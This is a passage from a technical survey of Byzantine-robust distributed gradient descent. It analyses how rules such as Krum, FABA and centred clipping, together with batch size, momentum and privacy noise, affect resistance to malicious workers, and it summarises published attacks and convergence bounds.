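| Multi-Krum, from $\kappa \le 4.43$ | 4.15 | 0.24 | 416 |
| Multi-Krum, from $\kappa \le 2.58$ | 2.42 | 0.41 | 242 |

The new constants depend almost entirely on the fraction of Byzantine workers, so the requirement no longer grows with the size of the cluster. This answers the question Blanchard and colleagues left open about the factor $\eta$. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, Krum's constant falls from 1,303 to 7.7. The next section turns to measurements of whether gradients in real training meet even the milder conditions.

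These conditions also fail near a minimum, because $g$ shrinks while the noise does not. With one batch per worker and no averaging over time, the theory no longer guarantees progress once $\|g\|^2$ falls to about $\kappa\sigma^2/b$. Larger batches and a smaller $\kappa$ both lower this threshold. In the running example with $b = 400$, the threshold corresponds to a gradient length of about 1.4 for Krum and 1.0 for Multi-Krum with the published bound, compared with 4.8 under the original theorem.

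Allouah and colleagues remove sampling noise altogether to show what else is left. In their theorem, every honest worker computes the gradient on all of its own data at each step, and the server finally returns the model at which its aggregated vector was shortest. After $T$ steps, the squared gradient of the honest workers' average loss at that model is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*)}{T},$$

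where $G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between honest workers' full gradients and their mean, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The second term vanishes as training continues. If all honest workers have the same full gradient, $G$ is zero and the gradient goes to zero for any finite $\kappa$, with no condition on its length along the way. Otherwise an error of up to $4\kappa G^2$ remains, about $31\,G^2$ for Krum and $18\,G^2$ for Multi-Krum in the example with 20 workers, and neither longer training nor larger batches will reduce it.

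## Is the required concentration reached in real training, and what batch size does it take?

Krum's original guarantee requires $\eta s < \|g\|$, where $s = \sigma/\sqrt b$ is the standard deviation of a worker's gradient. Solving for the batch size gives

$$b > \eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

Suppose a trial run with $b = 32$ shows a noise-to-signal ratio of 4, so an honest gradient's error is typically twice as long as $g$. Then $\sigma^2/\|g\|^2$ is $4 \cdot 32 = 128$. For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, $\eta^2$ is 91.2, so each worker needs at least 11,674 examples per step, about 365 times as many as in the trial. Together, the workers would compute about 233,000 gradients per step, nearly five times the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

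With the smaller constants derived from the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the minimum falls to 933 examples for Krum and 310 for Multi-Krum.

### The gradient noise scale

Practitioners call $\sigma^2/\|g\|^2$ the gradient noise scale and use it as a rough guide to batch size in ordinary training. A gradient averaged over that many examples has an error with about the same norm as $g$. Doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful when the batch is well below this size, but extra examples well above it mostly refine a direction that was already good enough.

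In ordinary distributed training, only the total batch $nb$ matters, because the server averages all the workers' gradients. If the total batch equals a noise scale of 128, each of the 20 workers could process just six or seven examples. Krum's condition applies to each worker's own batch, because the server compares the vectors before pooling them. Each worker therefore needs a batch of 91 times the noise scale, which brings the cluster's total to 1,824 times.

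The minimum batch size also grows as training succeeds, because it is inversely proportional to $\|g\|^2$. If $g$ shrinks to a tenth of its length while $\sigma^2$ stays the same, the minimum rises from 11,674 to 1.17 million. On a data set of 50,000 examples, workers that sample without replacement could satisfy the condition with smaller batches, because their batches would overlap. But each worker would still have to process about 48,000 examples, nearly the whole data set, at every step.

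The noise scale need not grow without limit if the model can fit every training example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so $\sigma^2$ vanishes along with $g$. In a well-conditioned least-squares problem of this kind, $\sigma^2$ and $\|g\|^2$ both shrink in proportion to the squared distance from the solution, so the noise scale stays bounded. Large neural networks can come close to fitting their training data exactly, so their noise scale may stay bounded too.

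### Measurements from 2019

El Mhamdi and colleagues measured what they call the variance-to-norm ratio, a worker's standard deviation divided by $\|g\|$. This is the square root of the noise-to-signal ratio used here. They used the set-up of their main experiments, in which 20 workers trained image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they do not say which of their five networks they measured. They averaged the ratio over the first 100 training steps for several batch sizes up to 256, and compared it with the limits for minimum-diameter averaging and Multi-Krum.

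| Rule | One Byzantine worker | Five Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Condition met, already at $b=32$ | Not met, even at $b=256$ |
| Multi-Krum | Not met, even at $b=256$ | Not met, even at $b=256$ |

The result for Multi-Krum partly reflects a loose theorem. The quoted limit for 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, is a ratio of 0.08, and Krum's original formula gives the same value ($\eta^2 = 144$, so $1/\eta = 0.083$). The bounds on $\kappa$ showed that most of that constant comes from the proof.

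The results for minimum-diameter averaging are more informative about the gradients themselves. With 18 workers and five Byzantine ones, the constant given earlier allows a ratio of up to 0.92, and the measured ratio was higher than that at $b = 256$. The noise-to-signal ratio was therefore above 0.84, whereas the mildest condition for Multi-Krum with four Byzantine workers out of 20 allows only 0.41. In this test, real gradients did not meet even the milder conditions at any batch size tried.

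The same comparison gives a rough range for the noise scale. The failure at $b=256$ implies that it must have been above 200, and the success at $b=32$ with one Byzantine worker implies that it was below about 3,000. The example's value of 128 was therefore somewhat generous. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, this range implies a batch size of about 500 to 7,000 examples per worker under the mildest Multi-Krum condition, and about 20,000 to 260,000 under Krum's original condition.

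These figures come from the start of training, when the condition is easiest to meet because $g$ is usually longest. They are also averages, while the guarantee requires the condition to hold at every step.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also attacked minimum-diameter averaging by having the Byzantine workers shift every coordinate slightly. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. The damage became clear only when more than a fifth of the workers were Byzantine, and larger batches reduced it. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the damage to the unmet variance condition, which fits the measurements. However, the experiment cannot isolate that cause, because adding attackers tightens the condition and also gives the attackers more weight in the average.

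### Noise added for privacy

Honest workers sometimes add random noise to their gradients before sending them, which widens the spread. They do this because a gradient can reveal the examples it was computed from, and a worker may not trust the server with its data. The usual privacy standard, differential privacy, requires that changing one example in the batch alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

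Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out what this does to the variance condition. Suppose that every example's gradient has length at most $C$, which workers can enforce by shortening longer ones. Replacing one example then moves a batch average by at most $2C/b$. Each worker adds independent normal noise to every coordinate, scaled to that limit, and the variance of its gradient rises from $\sigma^2/b$ to

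$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + \frac{8\,d\,C^2\log(1.25/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 b^2}.$$

The second term falls faster with $b$ than the first, but it is proportional to the number of parameters $d$. Shortening the gradients keeps $\sigma^2$ below $C^2$ however large the model is, so the privacy noise dominates in a large model. The batch size the condition requires then grows like $\sqrt d$ for minimum-diameter averaging with a fixed Byzantine fraction, and at least like $\sqrt{nd}$ for Krum.

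For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that minimum-diameter averaging needs a batch size above 5,000. That number is $\sqrt d$ without the constants. Including the constants gives about 35,000 for minimum-diameter averaging and 470,000 for Krum's original condition, with 20 workers (four of them Byzantine), $\epsilon$ just below 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Both figures assume that $g$ is as long as the limit $C$ allows, so the real requirement would be higher.

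Their experiment used a far smaller model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters that classifies phishing websites. Five of the 11 workers were Byzantine, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. With $b=50$, training worked with either the attacks or the privacy noise alone, but did noticeably worse with both. With $b=10$, the privacy noise alone disrupted training. With $b=500$, ten times the batch size that was enough for either one alone, the model reached its normal accuracy with both.

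*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* needs less noise for the same privacy because it accounts for how random sampling hides which examples are in a batch. The noise was still large in its tests, which used a network with 79,510 parameters and limited the length of workers' gradients to $C = 2$. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the paper's formula gives noise with a typical length of 12.3 at $b=50$, which is six times that limit, and 1.7 at $b=1{,}000$.

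The experiments used 15 workers, three or six of them Byzantine, and batch sizes $b$ from 25 to 1,500 per worker. In the harder settings, each worker needed a batch of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with a batch of about 50. With six Byzantine workers and $\epsilon = 0.05$, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, stayed below 60% under the stronger attack even at $b=1{,}500$. The same network reached 84–85% without attackers or privacy noise.

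The paper also concludes that batch size $b$ matters little when workers add no privacy noise. In the theory, this follows from bounding the sampling variance of a batch gradient by $\sigma^2$, the variance for one example, when the tighter bound $\sigma^2/b$ also holds. With the tighter bound, the guaranteed error falls as $b$ grows, with or without privacy noise. But batch size also had little effect in the experiments without privacy noise, and the loose bound doesn't explain that result.

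### Momentum as a substitute for larger batches

The probable explanation is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $v_t$, each worker in those experiments sent a running average that also contained its earlier ones. In one common form,

$$u_t = \beta\,u_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,v_t .$$

If the true gradient hardly changes over the averaging period, $u_t$ has the same expected value as $v_t$ but $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times its variance. With $\beta = 0.9$ this factor is 1/19, so momentum reduces the variance as much as a batch 19 times as large would, without any extra gradients. It would cut the batch size in the opening example from 11,674 to about 615.

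The experiments used $\beta = 0.99$, for which the factor is 1/199. Even the smallest batch, 25 examples, could then be as precise as one of nearly 5,000, so larger batches would improve little. Momentum could achieve this at most, because its average reaches back about 100 steps, and the gradient changes considerably over that time in a run of 300 steps.

### Larger batches mean fewer updates

So far larger batches have looked purely beneficial, apart from their cost. If the computing budget is fixed, however, doubling $b$ halves the number of updates. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, looked for the best compromise. (Their 2023 preprint was titled *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.)

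They assume iid data, workers that send momentum, and an aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most $c\,\alpha\rho^2$. Here $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, at most $2\sigma^2/b$, and $c$ is a constant of the rule. Let $K$ be the number of gradients that the honest workers compute in the whole run, so there are $T = K/(bn(1-\alpha))$ updates. Substituting this into a known convergence bound gives an upper limit on the average squared gradient. Only two of its terms depend on $b$:

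$$16\,\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{3c\alpha\,(1+c\alpha n)(1-\alpha)}{K\,b}} \;+\; \frac{32\,L\,\Delta\,n(1-\alpha)\,b}{K}.$$

As before, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The first term is part of the price of the attackers, and it falls as $b$ grows because the honest vectors move closer together. The second is the price of making fewer updates and rises with $b$. Their sum is smallest at

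$$b^* = \left(\frac{3c\alpha\,(1+c\alpha n)\,\sigma^4 K}{16\,L^2\Delta^2 n^2\,(1-\alpha)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

A higher Byzantine fraction makes the first term larger relative to the second, so the best batch size $b^*$ rises with $\alpha$. It also rises with the computation budget, though eight times as much computation only doubles it. Without Byzantine workers, the first term vanishes and the formula gives $b^* = 0$. Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as a reason to use tiny batches, which would waste time on communication and leave processors partly idle.

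The theorem does not cover Krum, because it assumes an error limit that is zero when $\alpha = 0$. The rule must then return the exact average, but Krum returns a single worker's vector. Yang and colleagues name centered clipping, which shortens vectors far from a reference point instead of discarding them, as a rule that qualifies. They add that similar results follow from the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which Krum has.

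### What happened to Krum on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. They divided the images among the workers at random, set $\beta = 0.9$, and trained every model for 160 epochs regardless of batch size. The Byzantine workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which shifts each coordinate by an amount based on the honest workers' standard deviation. For each batch size, the table gives the final test accuracy with Krum and the resulting number of updates.

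| $b$ | Updates | No Byzantine workers | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,250 | 91.08% | 55.84% | 38.55% |
| 64 | 15,625 | 89.98% | 63.22% | 54.15% |
| 128 | 7,813 | 89.71% | 75.06% | 55.98% |
| 256 | 3,906 | 89.15% | 84.47% | 59.28% |
| 512 | 1,953 | 86.15% | 85.68% | 83.42% |
| 1,024 | 977 | 84.97% | 83.48% | 83.45% |

With three Byzantine workers, raising the batch size $b$ from 32 to 512 examples more than doubled the accuracy, although the model received a sixteenth as many updates. With no Byzantine workers, the same change lowered accuracy by about five points. An operator has to choose $b$ before knowing whether anyone will attack, and 512 is a reasonable compromise here because accuracy is between 83% and 86% in all three columns.

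The best batch size was also larger with three attackers than with one for the other rules. It rose from 128 to 256 for the geometric median, and from 128 to 512 for both centered clipping and the coordinate-wise median. For Krum it rose from 512 to 1,024, but with three attackers the two sizes differ by only 0.03 points. With a fixed number of epochs, the formula for $b^*$ predicts an increase by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on $c$. The results agree with this about as well as one could expect, given that the bound is worst-case and the grid only tried powers of two.

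Krum's original theorem does not cover the last column at any batch size, because it requires at least $2f+3$ workers. With three Byzantine workers that means nine, and $\eta$ becomes infinite with eight. Krum still cannot select an arbitrarily distant vector in this case. Each score includes three neighbours, and a Byzantine worker has only two other Byzantine workers to count among them, so at least one neighbour must be honest.

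Larger batches probably did not help Krum detect the attack. The attackers' shift is proportional to the honest spread, so both shrink together and the malicious vectors are no more unusual at $b=512$ than at $b=32$. They do less harm, however, because the shift also shrinks relative to $g$. This does not explain the sudden rise from 59% to 83% between $b=256$ and $b=512$, where the spread falls by only 29%.

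A second attack left Krum at 10% accuracy, equal to random guessing among ten classes, at both batch sizes tested (32 and 512), because the attack's vectors do not shrink with the spread of the honest gradients. The larger batch did not reliably help the other rules. With three workers using this attack, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised accuracy from 83.60% to 86.24% for centered clipping and from 78.36% to 84.09% for the geometric median, but lowered it from 83.97% to 79.16% for the coordinate-wise median.

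Yang and colleagues also propose dividing the aggregated vector by its length, so that the step size alone determines how far the model moves. With Krum and three Byzantine workers under the first attack, this normalization raised accuracy from 83.42% to 85.12% at $b=512$, and from 38.55% to 43.47% at $b=32$. Increasing the batch size raised accuracy much more than normalization did. It also shortened training. In a test with centered clipping and no attack, 160 epochs took 2,007 seconds at $b=32$ and 315 seconds at $b=512$.

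These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 parameters, so these batch sizes can't be used to predict what a large current model would need. Yang and colleagues also chose the learning rate from eight values by the best final test accuracy, which favours every entry in the table. An operator under attack would have to choose the learning rate without knowing the final accuracy of each run.

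### Which part of the error depends on batch size

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the error that more training removes from the error that remains. For iid data, a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ and no momentum, they show that the average squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2/b+\Delta}{\sqrt T} \;+\; \frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{b}.$$

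More steps remove the first term but not the second. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis cannot remove the second term for plain SGD with a general rule of this kind. A better filter cannot avoid the problem altogether either. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 result that if a robust method ignores which worker sent which vector, its error is at least of the order of $\alpha$ times the variance of the honest gradients. So without memory, larger batches are the only way to reduce that variance when the workers and their data stay the same.

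When the workers use momentum, the second term disappears and the bound becomes $\big((1+\kappa)\sigma^2/b+\Delta\big)/\sqrt T$. Batch size then affects how quickly training converges but not where it ends up. The bound of Yang and colleagues, which also assumes momentum, similarly suggests that the choice of $b$ should hardly matter with a large enough budget, because at the best batch size the terms that depend on $b$ shrink like $K^{-2/3}$, faster than the leading term's $K^{-1/2}$.

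Yet batch size mattered a great deal in the experiments, even though the workers used momentum, probably because the theorem and the experiments use momentum differently. In the theorem, $1-\beta$ is proportional to the step size, which is smaller in longer runs, so workers average gradients over more steps. In the experiments, $\beta$ stayed at 0.9, which divides the variance by 19 however long training lasts. This leaves an error of roughly $\kappa\sigma^2/(19b)$, which still depends on the batch size $b$.

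In the running example with $b = 400$, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ would lower Krum's remaining error from the earlier calculated gradient length of 1.4 to about 0.32, the same as a batch of 7,600 without momentum. A higher $\beta$ would lower it further, but each vector would then contain more gradients from outdated models, and momentum would not reduce any lasting offset in a worker's data.

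## What if malicious gradients lie inside the honest spread?

A distance-based filter has nothing to go on when a harmful vector lies closer in than the honest ones do.

As shown earlier, when the noise spreads over many directions, two honest gradients lie about $\sqrt2\,s$ apart, where $s = \sigma/\sqrt b$, and a vector at distance $x$ from $g$ in an unrelated direction lies about $\sqrt{x^2+s^2}$ from each of them. If $x < s$, this distance is less than $\sqrt2\,s$, so the vector is closer to every honest gradient than the honest gradients are to one another.

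Being central therefore doesn't prove that a gradient is honest, and under Krum it makes the gradient more likely to be selected. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, each score is the sum of 14 squared distances. A single Byzantine vector scores $14(x^2+s^2)$, which is lower than every honest gradient's score if $x < s$. If all four Byzantine workers send the same vector, three of the 14 distances are zero and the score is $11(x^2+s^2)$, while an honest gradient scores $28s^2$ when $x \geq s$. Krum then selects the Byzantine vector at any distance up to $1.24\,s$.

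The harm this does depends on the length of $g$. The zero vector lies at distance $\|g\|$ from $g$ and stops training if the server selects it at every step. By the calculation above, four Byzantine workers can stop training this way once the noise-to-signal ratio $s^2/\|g\|^2$ exceeds 0.65, which in the running example means any batch size below 155. The guarantee derived from the robustness coefficient required a ratio below 0.14, so the ratio at which Krum stops being safe for this cluster lies between 0.14 and 0.65. El Mhamdi and colleagues' measurements implied a ratio above 0.84 at $b = 256$, early in training.

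Averaging the gradients that remain after filtering considerably reduces the attackers' effect. If four identical Byzantine vectors lie within about $s/\sqrt{1-2\alpha} = 1.29\,s$ of $g$, FABA keeps them and removes four honest gradients instead. The Byzantine vectors make up 4 of the 16 remaining vectors and shift the output by at most $0.32\,s$, about a quarter of the shift under Krum. This is slightly more than the honest average's random error of $0.25\,s$, but the attackers can shift the output in the same direction at every step, while the random error changes direction.

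### No single-step rule can avoid the error

Distance-based filtering cannot entirely remove the problem of malicious gradients inside the honest spread, because the same received vectors can be consistent with two different true gradients. A server might try rejecting vectors that are too close to the middle, since honest gradients are rarely there in high dimensions, but the same limit would apply.

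Suppose each gradient is a single number and 20% of a large number of workers are Byzantine. Consider two cases:

- An honest gradient is −4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so $g = -1$. The Byzantine workers send 4.
- An honest gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so $g = 1$. The Byzantine workers send −4.

In both cases the server receives about 20% of each extreme value and 60% zeros. Whatever it outputs is at least 1 away from $g$ in one of the two cases, so it cannot even determine the sign of the gradient. The honest variance is 3, so the squared error is a third of the variance. For a general Byzantine fraction, the same construction gives

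$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,s^2 ,$$

the same factor as the lower bound on the robustness coefficient. Larger batches reduce this error, but more workers do not.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives the limit as $\alpha\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is again the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, which is $2s^2$ here. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is $0.4\,s^2$, close to the third of $s^2$ found above.

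The example relies on honest noise with occasional large values. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if every honest vector lies within a known distance $\rho$ of the origin, the server can shorten all longer vectors to length $\rho$ before averaging, and the error is then of order $\alpha\rho$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha\,\rho$. These differ by a factor of ten when 1% of the workers are Byzantine.

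### Two attacks, and what FABA's tests left out

Two papers confirmed the weakness in practice. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reports that corrupting 20% of workers could degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, through small changes that existing defences did not detect. *Fall of Empires* (2019) reports breaking both Krum and the coordinate-wise median, and concludes that keeping the server's output within a bounded distance of $g$ is not enough.

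The tests of FABA and VBOR included no attacks of this kind. In 2019, Xia and colleagues tested FABA only against random noise, and in the results they show, each Byzantine coordinate was a random number between −0.25 and 0.25. In ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, such a vector has a length of about 480, so it was probably easy to spot. In 2020, Xia and colleagues added only the random labels and single altered coordinates described earlier. A gradient computed on random labels may well fall inside the honest spread, but it isn't designed to do harm there.

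The 2019 experiment on handwritten digits used batches of only four examples per worker, so the honest gradients must have been widely spread. A malicious gradient hidden among them can do the most damage when the spread is wide. FABA's good results there are evidence that it handles crude faults, but they do not test the premise that a harmful gradient must lie far from the true one.

### Why past steps help

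An attacker who hides inside the spread has to push in a consistent direction to achieve much, and this consistency becomes detectable over time. Suppose the server adds up each worker's gradients over $T$ steps and compares the sums. The true gradient changes as the model moves, but it contributes equally to every honest worker's sum, so it cancels in the comparison. A steady bias of length $x$ grows linearly to $Tx$, as the lasting offset from a random split does, while independent noise adds up to only $\sqrt T\,s$.

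| Steps | Total from a bias of $0.1\,s$ | Total from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1\,s$ | $s$ |
| 100 | $10\,s$ | $10\,s$ |
| 400 | $40\,s$ | $20\,s$ |
| 10,000 | $1{,}000\,s$ | $100\,s$ |

The two are equal after $(s/x)^2$ steps, which is 100 for a bias of $0.1\,s$. An attacker can stay hidden longer with a smaller bias, but after $T$ steps the largest bias that still goes undetected is about $s/\sqrt T$. The harm an undetected worker can do per step therefore shrinks as training continues.

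This requires the server to know which worker sent which vector at every step. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that rules without this knowledge can fail no matter how long training lasts. They call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the vectors among the workers at each step does not change its result. Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise median have this property, as does any rule that uses only the current step's vectors and treats workers alike.

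In the two cases above, suppose the true gradient is $\mu\theta - 1$ in one and $\mu\theta + 1$ in the other, with the same noise and Byzantine behaviour as before. The loss has its minimum at $1/\mu$ in the first case and at $-1/\mu$ in the second. If the server receives only an unlabelled collection of vectors at each step, it cannot distinguish the two cases, however many steps it runs. In at least one of them, its final loss exceeds the minimum by $1/(2\mu)$ or more.

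With labels, the cases are easy to tell apart. Apart from the common term $\mu\theta$, an honest worker's gradients in the first case average −1 over time and a Byzantine worker's average 4, so the honest majority is obvious after a few dozen steps.

The general theorem covers losses that curve upwards at least as strongly as a parabola with curvature $\mu$. For every permutation-invariant method, some loss of this kind leaves the final value above the minimum by an amount of order $\alpha s^2/\mu$. This is a persistent error that grows without limit only as $\mu$ approaches zero, although the paper's abstract describes it as divergence. The theorem also requires $\alpha n \ge 4(1+\log T)$. For 10,000 steps that means at least 41 Byzantine workers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a cluster of 20 machines.

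Memory does not help if different workers can be Byzantine at each step, because no worker then has a consistent record. In that setting the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so an attacker cannot keep returning under new identities.

### A filter on accumulated gradients

Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li turned this idea into a filter in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They assume that the loss is convex, that no honest gradient is ever farther than $M$ from $g$, and that the best model $\theta^*$ lies within distance $D$ of the starting model $\theta_1$. For each worker $i$, the server keeps two running sums:

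$$B_i = \sum_t v_i^{(t)}, \qquad A_i = \sum_t v_i^{(t)}\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_1).$$

At each step it does the following:

1. It chooses a reference sum $B_{\text{med}}$, which can be any worker's $B_i$ that has more than half of all the workers' sums within a threshold $\mathcal T_B$. For the numbers $A_i$ it takes the ordinary median.
2. It permanently excludes every worker whose $B_i$ is farther than $\mathcal T_B$ from the reference, or whose $A_i$ is farther than $\mathcal T_A$ from the median. It also excludes a worker whose current gradient is more than $4M$ from a reference gradient chosen in a similar way.
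3. It adds up the current gradients of the remaining workers, divides by $n$ and takes the step.

The thresholds are $\mathcal T_B = 4M\sqrt{T\log(16nT/p)}$ and $\mathcal T_A = D\,\mathcal T_B$, where $T$ is the planned number of steps and $p$ is the allowed failure probability. Both grow like $\sqrt T$, as honest noise does.

The second sum is necessary because a worker could change the direction of its push as the model moves, so that its errors cancel in $B_i$ but still do harm. In a convex problem, the harm from a worker's errors $e_t$ depends on their components along the line from the best model to the current one. That total splits into two parts:

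$$\sum_t e_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) = \sum_t e_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_1) + (\theta_1-\theta^*)\cdot\sum_t e_t .$$

The test on $A_i$ limits the first part, and the test on $B_i$ limits the second because $\theta_1-\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length at most $D$. A Byzantine worker that passes both tests can remain until the end, but its effect on training is negligible.

To bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the method needs a number of steps of order

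$$\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and constants such as $M$ and $D$. The first two terms are the usual cost of SGD with $n$ workers, and the third is the price of the attackers. As in Fan and colleagues' bound, adding workers beyond about $1/\alpha^2$ brings little. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the terms in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

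Alistarh and colleagues compare the filter with memory to a server that makes every step safe on its own. With such a server, each worker would have to average about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per step for about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 20 workers and four attackers, each worker would compute on the order of a million gradients, compared with about a thousand for the filter.

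The constants are less favourable, since with 20 workers and $p = 0.01$, a steady bias of $0.1M$ crosses the threshold only if the run lasts about 33,000 steps, not 100. Alistarh and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. A later filter, from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extends the idea to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, but it still requires a hard limit on the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues object that even normally distributed noise violates such a limit, and that permanently excluding a worker is a high-risk decision. The filter could also exclude an honest worker whose gradients have a lasting offset.

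### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, the workers store the history in running averages of their gradients, and the server never has to exclude anyone. At $\beta = 0.9$, averaging cuts the noise variance to 1/19, so the typical error shrinks from $s$ to $0.23\,s$. A steady bias does not shrink, so it becomes larger relative to the spread.

A bias of $0.1\,s$ would still be well inside a spread of $0.23\,s$. Reducing the noise to the level of that bias requires a $\beta$ of about 0.98, which corresponds to averaging about 100 gradients, the same number as in the table. This may partly explain why Krum still lost so much accuracy at small batch sizes in Yang and colleagues' experiments with $\beta = 0.9$.

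The drawback of momentum is that most of the average consists of gradients from earlier models. At $\beta = 0.9$, the gradients in it are nine steps old on average. If the model moves at most $\eta$ per step and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average can differ from the current gradient by up to $9L\eta$ even without noise. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) proves a convergence bound in which the term for movement of the model is 37 times as large at $\beta = 0.9$ as without momentum, and 397 times as large at $\beta = 0.99$. Smaller steps compensate for this but slow training down.

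Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the step size and $1-\beta$ together. Both shrink as the number of steps or the Byzantine fraction grows. The average squared gradient over $T$ steps is then at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\alpha\Big)},$$

which goes to zero for iid data, like the bound of Ruan and colleagues for momentum. The attackers' part contains $\alpha$, where the corresponding factor in Alistarh and colleagues' step count was $\alpha^2$. The weaker result comes with a weaker assumption, since the noise needs only a finite variance. The theorem requires the same error limit as the bound of Yang and colleagues, a constant times $\alpha\rho^2$, which again leaves out Krum.

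### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping to meet that requirement. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally its own output from the previous step, and computes

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|v_i-v\|}\Big).$$

Centered clipping takes the difference between each worker's vector and a reference vector $v$, shortens every difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and adds the average of the differences to $v$. It discards no vector, and each of the $n$ workers can move the output by at most $\tau/n$.

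In the earlier example, the honest values are 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the Byzantine value is −3. If the previous output was 1.0 and $\tau = 0.5$, the server shortens the Byzantine value's difference from that output from −4 to −0.5 and outputs 0.94. The honest values average 1.03, and all six values average 0.36. The output would still be 0.94 if the attacker had sent −3,000,000.

Clipping limits how far attackers can together shift the aggregate to $\alpha\tau$ per pass. It does not identify malicious vectors hidden in the honest spread, because it leaves any vector within $\tau$ of the reference unchanged. Momentum makes the limit useful by narrowing the honest spread, which lets the server choose a smaller $\tau$ without shortening many honest vectors.

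The proven guarantee is far weaker than this suggests. For $\alpha \le 0.1$ and a suitable $\tau$, the expected squared error after $l$ passes is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\alpha)^l\;\mathbb E\|v_0-h\|^2 + 4000\,\alpha\rho^2 ,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting point and $h$ the honest average. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each further pass reduces the first term by only 3%, and the second term allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants. The server also needs some idea of the honest spread to set $\tau$, although in their tests accuracy hardly changed when $\tau$ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000.

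Those tests trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in the test with the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, every rule without momentum, including centred clipping, lost significant accuracy. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test and came very close to training without attackers under both attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues ran each experiment at least twice, which is few for comparing rules that perform similarly.

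### Double momentum and Muon

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) applies momentum twice. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a running average of that average, then sends compressed changes in the second average. When the newest entry has a small weight, the variance is about half that of single momentum. At $\beta = 0.9$, it is 1/38 of the original gradient variance, compared with 1/19 for single momentum.

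Single momentum with a larger $\beta$ gives much of this gain too. At $\beta = 0.95$, it has a variance of 1/39 and an average gradient age of 19 steps, almost the same trade-off as double momentum at 0.9, where the average age is 18 steps. Double momentum helps more clearly when workers compress their vectors by sending only the largest entries to save bandwidth. The second average makes the term that combines compression error and gradient noise shrink faster as the averaging period grows.

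Li and colleagues prove that their method reduces the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$ within on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps, without large batches. A second version needs only about $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps because each worker also computes the gradient of its current examples at the previous model and uses the difference to update its old average. This reduces staleness but requires two gradients per example. When workers' data differ, both versions still leave the error of order $\kappa G^2$ described earlier. In tests on a small classification problem with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, both converged faster than earlier compressed methods.

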